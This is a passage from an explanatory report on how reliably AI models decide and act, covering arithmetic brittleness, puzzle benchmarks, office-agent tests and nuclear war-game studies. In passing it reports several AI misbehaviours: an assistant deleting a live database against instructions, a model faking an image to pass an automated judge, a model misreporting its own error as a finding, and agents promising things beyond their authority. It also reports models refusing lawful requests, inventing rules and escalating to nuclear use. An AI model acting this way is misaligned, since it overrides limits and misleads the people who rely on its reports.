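A choice can also go wrong because of a detail that should make no difference. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates. They filled these with new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the set, then tested 25 models. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points.

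Luck alone could produce these gaps. If a model had an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 16 points. It is more telling that, for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the top of the range for the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, the average drop was negligible.

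Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini by more than 65 per cent, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also did significantly worse. Most models did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

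Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The kiwi error fits that account well. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number nearly always works. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added relevant conditions to some questions, such as an extra price band for a phone call. That is weaker evidence of brittleness, because the added conditions make the questions harder.

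Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided this difficulty by changing only the numbers in one simple problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was almost always right for one choice of numbers and almost always wrong for another, a difference too large to be due to chance.

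The models did well on control questions about the same families, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the original, so the models could evidently read the problem and do the addition. Their mistake on the original was not counting Alice as one of her brother's sisters, and whether they made it depended on numbers that are irrelevant to that relationship.

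Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B went from near zero to strong results after training on similar problems. A later model may get a famous trick question right only because the question was in its training data.

The paper appeared in January 2026, but the models it names date from 2023 to early 2025. Researchers have made comparable changes to medical questions, where wrong answers have more serious consequences. There seem to be no published measurements of how much the performance of late-2026 models still fluctuates on everyday arithmetic. GPT-4o's performance dropped negligibly in 2024 when names and numbers changed, which suggests that such changes should have little effect on newer models. That result is weaker evidence about irrelevant remarks, which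 even the reasoning models of the time handled badly.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), another Apple team made four puzzles larger while keeping their rules fixed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

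Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

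A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A tower of thirteen disks takes 8,191 moves, and at roughly ten tokens a move the answer would not fit within the 64,000-token limit. This is a good objection to the scores on the largest towers, but it doesn't explain the collapse, because Shojaee and colleagues report that accuracy fell to near zero while the models were still well below the limit.

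Small slips could explain more of the drop in scores. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right will finish a ten-disk tower without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time, and a twelve-disk tower less than 2 per cent of the time. Its score would fall almost to zero even though its grasp of the puzzle was the same at every size. This wouldn't explain why the models wrote less on the harder puzzles. The *Comment* suggests that they had some awareness of their own limits, in which case they may have stopped because the full answer would have been too long.

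The most damaging objection is that some of the puzzles have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, the boat held three people. Mathematicians have long known from an older version of this puzzle that a three-person boat is enough for five pairs but not for six. A model that correctly answered "impossible" would get no credit, so a score of zero on puzzles with six or more pairs carries no information.

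The *Comment* also objects to measuring difficulty by the length of the solution. A simple rule determines each of the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk tower, whereas River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves but requires the player to search for them. If a model writes a short program that prints the right moves for any number of disks, it has a correct method for solving the puzzle, even if it could never write out all the moves itself.

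As its critics say, the experiment doesn't establish a general limit on reasoning. But the models did no better when given the algorithm, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a procedure. Gemma similarly calculated the right button and then pressed another. Such errors matter less for a current agent that can run code, because it can have a program make the thousand moves.

### Slay the Spire

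Games are a more demanding test of choosing, because each decision affects the ones that follow. In Slay the Spire, a player climbs a tower of increasingly dangerous opponents and builds a deck of cards along the way. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models play the game by clicking on the screen. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at the base difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98 per cent.

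The game is almost ten years old, so models may have learned a great deal about it from players' guides. To check this, the researchers also used the sequel, which came out in 2026:

| Hardest setting | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 17% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | 95% |

Astra did well enough in the sequel to suggest that it doesn't depend only on old guides, although the sequel's hardest setting is also easier than the original's. On the original's hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent of runs, slightly more than Astra, and the other models won almost none.

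The hardest setting is a much harder task, so the fall from 98 to 17 per cent is not brittleness in the sense used here. But the best human players win most runs at that setting, so the models must be losing many games that they could have won. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 struggled most late in the game because they put safety first. A player who avoids every risk early may be too weak to survive later. This resembles greediness, since the choice that looks best now leads to losses many turns later. If this explanation is right, the best models of late 2026 know the game well but still misjudge when a risk is worth taking.

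### Noisy people and sensitive models

Two people with the same information often decide differently, and one person's decisions may vary from day to day. Psychologists call this variation noise. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, summarises experiments in which Yuanjun Feng, Vivek Choudhary and Yash Raj Shrestha gave people and leading language models the same scenarios about risk and trade-offs. The models often matched people's accuracy and were far more consistent when a scenario was repeated, but changing a small detail of the scenario affected their decisions more than it affected people's.

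The summary gives no figures, and a sharp reaction to a small change isn't always a mistake. Max's two routes to F are equally good when the chance of a closure is 20 per cent, so he should go through C if it is 19 per cent and through E if it is 21. A perfect decision-maker would switch every time, while a group of people making noisy choices would shift gradually from one route to the other. Near the switching point, a wrong choice loses very little time, about six seconds here. A reaction is clearly wrong if the detail has no bearing on the decision, as with Alice's brothers, or if the model switches when one option is much better. NTU describes large swings when the meaning of the situation had barely changed. These sound harmful, but we would need to know the size of the resulting losses to confirm it.

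Low noise also has a drawback. If a hundred drivers each misjudge the chance of a closure in their own way, some will go through C and others through E, so some of the parcels will arrive on time. If all hundred follow the same model and it misreads a detail, they will all end up at the same closed road. The consistency is also unreliable, since researchers have found that language models give inconsistent answers in war games.

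## Reliability over long and changing tasks

A job that takes hours consists of many small decisions, and one bad decision can spoil the result. If a job has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p however the others went, the chance of getting through all of them is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
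| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents depart from this formula, partly because they can repair their mistakes, as Max does when he finds himself at D instead of E and drives on from there. An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors in effect raises its success per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. But to notice a mistake, an agent needs an expectation of what should have happened, so repair depends on its world model. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a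 live database although its instructions forbade it.

Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that has misread its instructions will get many steps wrong in one job and none in the next. At the extreme, a 1 per cent error rate per step could mean that one job in 100 is wrong from start to finish and the other 99 are perfect. The success rate for 100-step jobs would then be 99 per cent, rather than the 37 per cent expected if errors were independent. Clustered errors are harder to catch, however, because a second copy of the model asked to check the work will probably misread the instructions in the same way.

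### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

Most tests report average success. Somebody who gives an agent the same kind of task every day also needs to know how often it will succeed every time. A measure called pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to Yao and others in 2024, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds at task t with probability pₜ, then:

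> pass^k = average over all tasks of (pₜ)ᵏ

Here are three invented agents with the same average:

| Agent | Average success | All of 8 attempts | At least 1 of 8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds at 80% of tasks, never at the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Always succeeds at half the tasks, 60% of the time at the rest | 80% | 51% | over 99.9% | 0.52 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time at every task | 80% | 17% | over 99.9% | 0.36 |

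The last column shows outcome consistency, a measure by Rabanser and colleagues. It is the average of (2pₜ − 1)² over tasks, which equals 1 for a task if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Unlike the average success rate, it separates consistent error from random error.

Which kind of error is worse depends on whether anyone can easily check the result. The agent in the bottom row scores very poorly on pass^8, but if a computer can verify its answers, as with a formal mathematical proof, the agent can try eight times and keep an answer that passes. Retrying doesn't help the agent in the top row, but its user can find out which tasks it fails at and give those to a person. Most office work has no automatic check, so random failures there go straight to the customer.

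Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness, which comes close to measuring brittleness directly, is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a different order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the rare catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

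The measures are only partly independent of accuracy, although the researchers describe them as independent. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time can't score below about 0.96 for outcome consistency, however its failures are spread. Reliability can therefore lag behind accuracy for a while, but it has to catch up as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The paper dates from February 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

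### Time horizons

Researchers also describe reliability by the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. Researchers estimate these horizons by testing the model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the results.

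Suppose a model fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, which is the compounding formula with minutes as steps. Its 80 per cent horizon is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32 per cent, of its 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours would have a horizon of only about 2 hours 35 minutes at 80 per cent, and seven minutes at 99 per cent. So a model reported to do a full day's work may still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised for ten minutes on an important task.

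When the research organisation METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 50 per cent of the time on tasks about an hour long and 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long. Those figures are now out of date, but the gap between the two lengths is wider than it would be if the model failed at a constant rate throughout a task. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model fails at some short ones and succeeds at some long ones.

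In more varied work, length may not predict difficulty at all. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found no time horizon in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models failed to transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but finished in minutes some programming that would take a person hours. A horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do at a one-hour job in an architect's office.

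### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

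Better harnesses account for some of the rise. For the mid-2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that opens the finished files and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises the files. The critic helped because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. In the compounding formula, the critic raises the share of errors caught. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, though with a larger budget, so the models must have improved a great deal too.

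An automated critic can miss flaws in work it cannot inspect properly. The Center also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the older models' overall success rate. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges, and overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver photorealistic images. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the picture instead. Anybody who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but the judge had trouble operating the software. As models get better at producing work that looks right, superficial checks become less informative.

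Even at a score of 41.3 per cent, clients would reject almost three in five results. The score also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same projects if it tried again. The projects can be long, but they don't test how the agent handles changing tasks, because the brief is complete at the start and stays the same.

### Work from a research organisation

Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI tested whether six models could do the work of its own staff. The models got 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would receive. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

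Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best in October, with work that met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Every result would have needed revision or been unacceptable if a person had submitted it. The researchers warn against reading 65 per cent as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

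In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees.

Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and Epoch may judge charts more strictly than most. The test also becomes harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Many offices will probably automate work in the same way, one task at a time, while models' average performance on the remaining tasks stays below the standard.

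A similar gap between partial and full success appears in sales work. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models averaged between 85 and 91 per cent on a benchmark by the software company Rox, but that leading models fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks. Occasional failures on individual requirements could explain this gap without any special weakness in the models. If a task had 11 requirements and a model independently met each one 90 per cent of the time, it would meet all of them only 31 per cent of the time.

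### A simulated day at the office

Workplaces also change during a task. When a colleague falls behind or a customer cancels, the agent has to revise both its plan and its understanding of the situation. Early agents did this badly. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes tests from early 2026 in which three agent systems handled many office tasks at once. The completion rate fell from 16.7 to 8.7 per cent as the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46.

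*ORGWorld* (Wong, December 2026) introduces a harder test and reports much better results. The test contains 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that spans several departments, and only its colleagues can complete some parts of the project. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to work out what it is responsible for, change its priorities and follow the handbook's procedures through steps that depend on each other.

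Software checks the business results, the deadlines and a list of prohibited actions, and the agent passes a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6 per cent), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4 per cent). Of the 18 models, 13 passed fewer than one day in five.

A score of 69.6 per cent is impressive because a perfect day requires so much. If a day had 20 separate responsibilities, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 98.2 per cent of the time to reach that score. An employer would still find it low, because five days in a row would all be perfect only about 16 per cent of the time if each day's result were independent of the others. In a real company, the days would not be independent, since an agent could learn from Monday's mistake, or the mistake could still be in the records on Friday. With only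 56 days, Fable's lead over Gemini could be luck, but the gap between these two and the bottom 13 is too large to be luck.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) puts an agent in one of 60 occupations for a simulated day, with work arriving by email, chat and calendar. Other language models play the 482 colleagues who appear across its 100 tasks. The agents passed 92.8 per cent of the checks that were difficult for technical reasons, but only 69.7 per cent of those that were difficult for organisational reasons. All 20 combinations of model and settings showed the same pattern. The agents usually got the work done, but they often made decisions or promises, or shared information, when that was somebody else's job.

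### Running a business

Running a business tests reliability over many days, because early decisions affect what is possible later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, well above the $844 that the one human participant ended with. But in its worst run it sold nothing. It acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, tried to stock the missing goods, and then decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI.

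That was a model from 2024, and current models are far more capable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a real business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It wrote the first issues from the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, set prices and drew up a marketing plan. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this work.

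But he stopped Fable before the launch because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them good value. Some of the systems the business needed did not exist yet, and Fable seemed to assume they would be easy to build. It estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. The experiment shows that Fable can plan a business about as well as a good student, but not whether it can run one for a year. The vending machine experiment tested running a business but hardly any planning, and the old model's worst failure there came from losing track of a delivery.

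### Faulty pictures, missing context, tools and instructions

That failure is a clear case of a wrong state. The model's rules for running the machine were fine, but its information about what was in the storeroom was wrong. It then interpreted later events to fit that error and treated the ordinary daily fee as a crime.

One of Epoch's examples looks like a wrong causal model instead. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Missing context doesn't explain this error well, because Astra had chosen the limit itself. This happened in the autumn of 2026 with one of the strongest models available, which had just learned the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games almost perfectly. But the games gave it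 constant feedback, while nothing in the experiment contradicted its first explanation.

Other failures have more to do with tools. Scale AI analysed the failed submissions of the 2025 agents to the Remote Labor Index. In 45.6 per cent of them the work was not good enough, and 35.7 per cent included incomplete or malformed results, such as videos that stopped early or empty folders. An agent that can't open a video editor properly may have no way to see that its video stops early. Tools and agents' ability to use them have since improved, though there is still plenty of room for failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

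The overstepping in *CoworkerBench* is harder to classify. An agent that promises a customer a discount may not have represented who has the authority to grant one, which is as much a part of the company's state as its warehouse stock. Or it may have represented this and made the promise anyway, like Max turning towards C out of habit. Asking the agent beforehand who has to approve the discount could distinguish the two cases. If it answers correctly and still makes the promise, a better model of the company won't help.

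A model can produce a result that is correct but not what the user wanted. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless 15-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He wonders whether to blame the model's weakness, a difference in taste or his own failure to specify what he wanted. Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, because he had asked for something fun that didn't punish the reader.

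Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and running the task again. If the failure disappears when the agent gets a missing document, a working tool or a clearer request, its model of the situation was probably good enough. On ARC-AGI-3, letting models keep their reasoning between moves showed how much of their failure had come from memory. Researchers have not yet run such comparisons for most of the office tests, so those scores measure the model, harness and instructions together. Employers want to know how that combination performs, but the scores are poor evidence about world models in particular.

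## Military and crisis decisions

When an agent fails at an office task, researchers can give it a better tool or a clearer request and run the task again. A government that follows a model's advice in a war or other crisis can't rerun events to learn how its other options would have turned out. Even a good outcome is hard to interpret. If the government makes a threat and no attack follows, the threat may have worked, or the other side may never have planned to attack.

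War also involves an opponent. So far, streets in Max's town have closed for reasons that had nothing to do with him. Suppose instead that a rival wants to delay him and closes one street each day, either B to C or E to F. Driving from B to F takes 10 minutes through C and 12 through E, plus 10 if Max runs into the closed street. If he always takes the faster route, the rival will learn to close it and he will need 20 minutes every day. He does better to choose his route by tossing a coin each morning, because his expected time is then 16 minutes whichever street the rival closes.

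A forecast based on last month's closures would mislead Max, since the rival reacts to his habits. Being predictable is itself a weakness, because a rival with access to the language model Max uses could ask it for a route a thousand times and learn what it tends to recommend.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) separates predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people. Weather follows well-understood laws and meteorologists measure it closely, yet forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Human decisions are harder to observe and less well understood. Researchers have adequately validated few military models that go beyond physics. Some uncertainty about an enemy's next move would remain no matter how much data an army collected.

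Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that records of combat are scarce and that deception and gaps in sensor coverage skew them. Nuclear crises between great powers are rarer still, and none has ended in nuclear use. Even 20 such crises without nuclear use would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of nuclear use of up to 14 per cent in each.

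### From summarising reports to deciding

How much these difficulties matter depends on the model's job:

| Role | What the model has to get right | Who could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | What the reports say | An analyst who reads the originals |
| Proposing options | Which actions are possible and where each would lead | Staff officers, unless a good option is missing |
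| Playing a side in a war game | How a particular government would behave | Experts on that government |
| Judging a war game | What each move would cause | Experienced umpires |
| Recommending targets | What is at a place now, and whether the law permits an attack | Analysts and lawyers, if they have time |
| Deciding | All of this, and which outcomes matter most | Often nobody, until afterwards |

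A single product can cover several of these roles. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts, drafts plans and sends commands to a remote vehicle. They worry that people will use such a system for tasks nobody has tested it on.

Militaries are already experimenting with models that propose courses of action. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system was given this task at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. The US Army Cyber Institute is developing a tool that would let commanders simulate courses of action during live operations. Early experiments showed both potential benefits and practical constraints, according to *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026). Good measurements of planning skill are only starting to appear. *MA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for operational planning, whereas most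 earlier research tested how models behave rather than how competent they are.

Models have also played against people. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT 4.0 represented Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and NATO had five turns to work out what was happening and respond. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can replace people in such games. She argues that professional games study how people decide, and people hold grudges, forget things and care about survival. This objection is strong if the model is supposed to predict what a real government would do, but matters less if it only has to confront the human players with a move they hadn't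 considered.

The table's top row is probably the safest for current models. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found models more reliable at identifying facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing conflicting values or resolving ambiguity. Some models invented rules to justify an action, while others refused lawful requests. But a written scenario already contains the relevant facts, while in a real operation someone may have planted false ones.

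### The first war games with language models

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a simulated conflict in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and others had five off-the-shelf models control eight nations without human oversight. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five models showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. They tended to start arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in when the models escalated.

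A game played only by models can't show whether people would have behaved less dangerously. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* by giving national-security experts and simulated players the same fictional crisis. It is set in 2026, when a US carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players act as members of the US National Security Council and recommend rules of engagement to the president. The simulated players could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers.

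A third early study, by Shrivastava and others, found that models often give different answers to the same crisis. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rewording the prompt or just running it again changed the models' decisions.

The models tested in these experiments are now outdated, but the experiments established which questions to ask, and researchers studied those questions again in 2026 with newer models.

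### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options, while the software gave each option a numerical value. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had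 the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, in about 650 choices. The results differed between models and, even more, between games with and without a deadline:

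| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

The win counts exclude games in which a model played itself. The last column includes all-out wars that resulted from accidents. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which an accident then raised. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

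GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every one of those games against another model. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won most of its games. A test without deadlines would have made the model look safely restrained. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

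The models predicted each other fairly well until the situation changed. GPT-5.2 had often made threats without carrying them out. In one game, Gemini noted that this habit might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. GPT-5.2's behavior in calm conditions was no longer a reliable guide when the deadline came. It launched a major attack, and Gemini lost. This resembles the bandit experiments, in which Gemma calculated the right button but pressed a different one, although Gemini's error was to notice a danger and then give it too little weight in its forecast.

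Twenty-one games are enough to show a difference as large as GPT-5.2's, but not to estimate each model's rates precisely. All three models are also several versions old.

### Where the escalation comes from

The high rate of nuclear use has at least four possible sources: the models, the wording of their instructions, the crisis they were given, and the rules of the game. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that the cause is the training data, which contains plenty of writing about coercion and deterrence but comparatively little about how to step back.

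League and Dawson (2026) got a different result from their own game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players de-escalated without even a demonstration. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

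League and Dawson suggest that escalation may depend more on the game's objectives than on the model's disposition. In the decision rule, the cause would then lie in U, the goal, rather than in P, the model of the world. They don't claim to have shown this. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players started without specified goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. A few peaceful games are also weak evidence. If half of all games led to nuclear use, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three games.

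Payne's rules give their hypothesis some support. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Players saw the results of all earlier turns, so they could learn that escalation gained territory. A player trying to win had little reason to make a concession. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but the score did not count civilian deaths. A model that understood the game perfectly might well have used nuclear weapons, so the experiment gives little evidence that the models misunderstood the situation.

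Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, also tested GPT-5.2, which makes their study a useful comparison. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. The scenarios had no opponent and no score. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

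Part of the contrast with Payne arises because a game gives each side many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Two players who each chose it 2 per cent of the time, independently, would produce nuclear use in about 48 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns. So a rate that looks like strong restraint in single questions could be alarming over a long crisis. But the number of turns can't explain why GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Those games averaged 11 turns, and at 2 per cent per turn it would have used nuclear weapons in only about a fifth of games that long. Something about the game or the scenarios must have changed its choices.

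The list of options may also affect what models choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. When they did, they usually combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Most of these answers were close to what the same model had chosen before, so the list itself seems to have only a modest effect.

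#### An experiment to separate the causes

To find the cause, researchers would have to vary these features one by one and in combination. A basic design could vary four: whether the players have an explicit objective to win, whether they choose from a list or write their own moves, whether the rules reward the side that escalates further, and whether there is a deadline. This gives 16 versions of the game. If a model played each version 30 times, it would play 480 games, 240 with a deadline and 240 without, with the same split for each of the other features. That is enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 50 to 65 per cent quite reliably.

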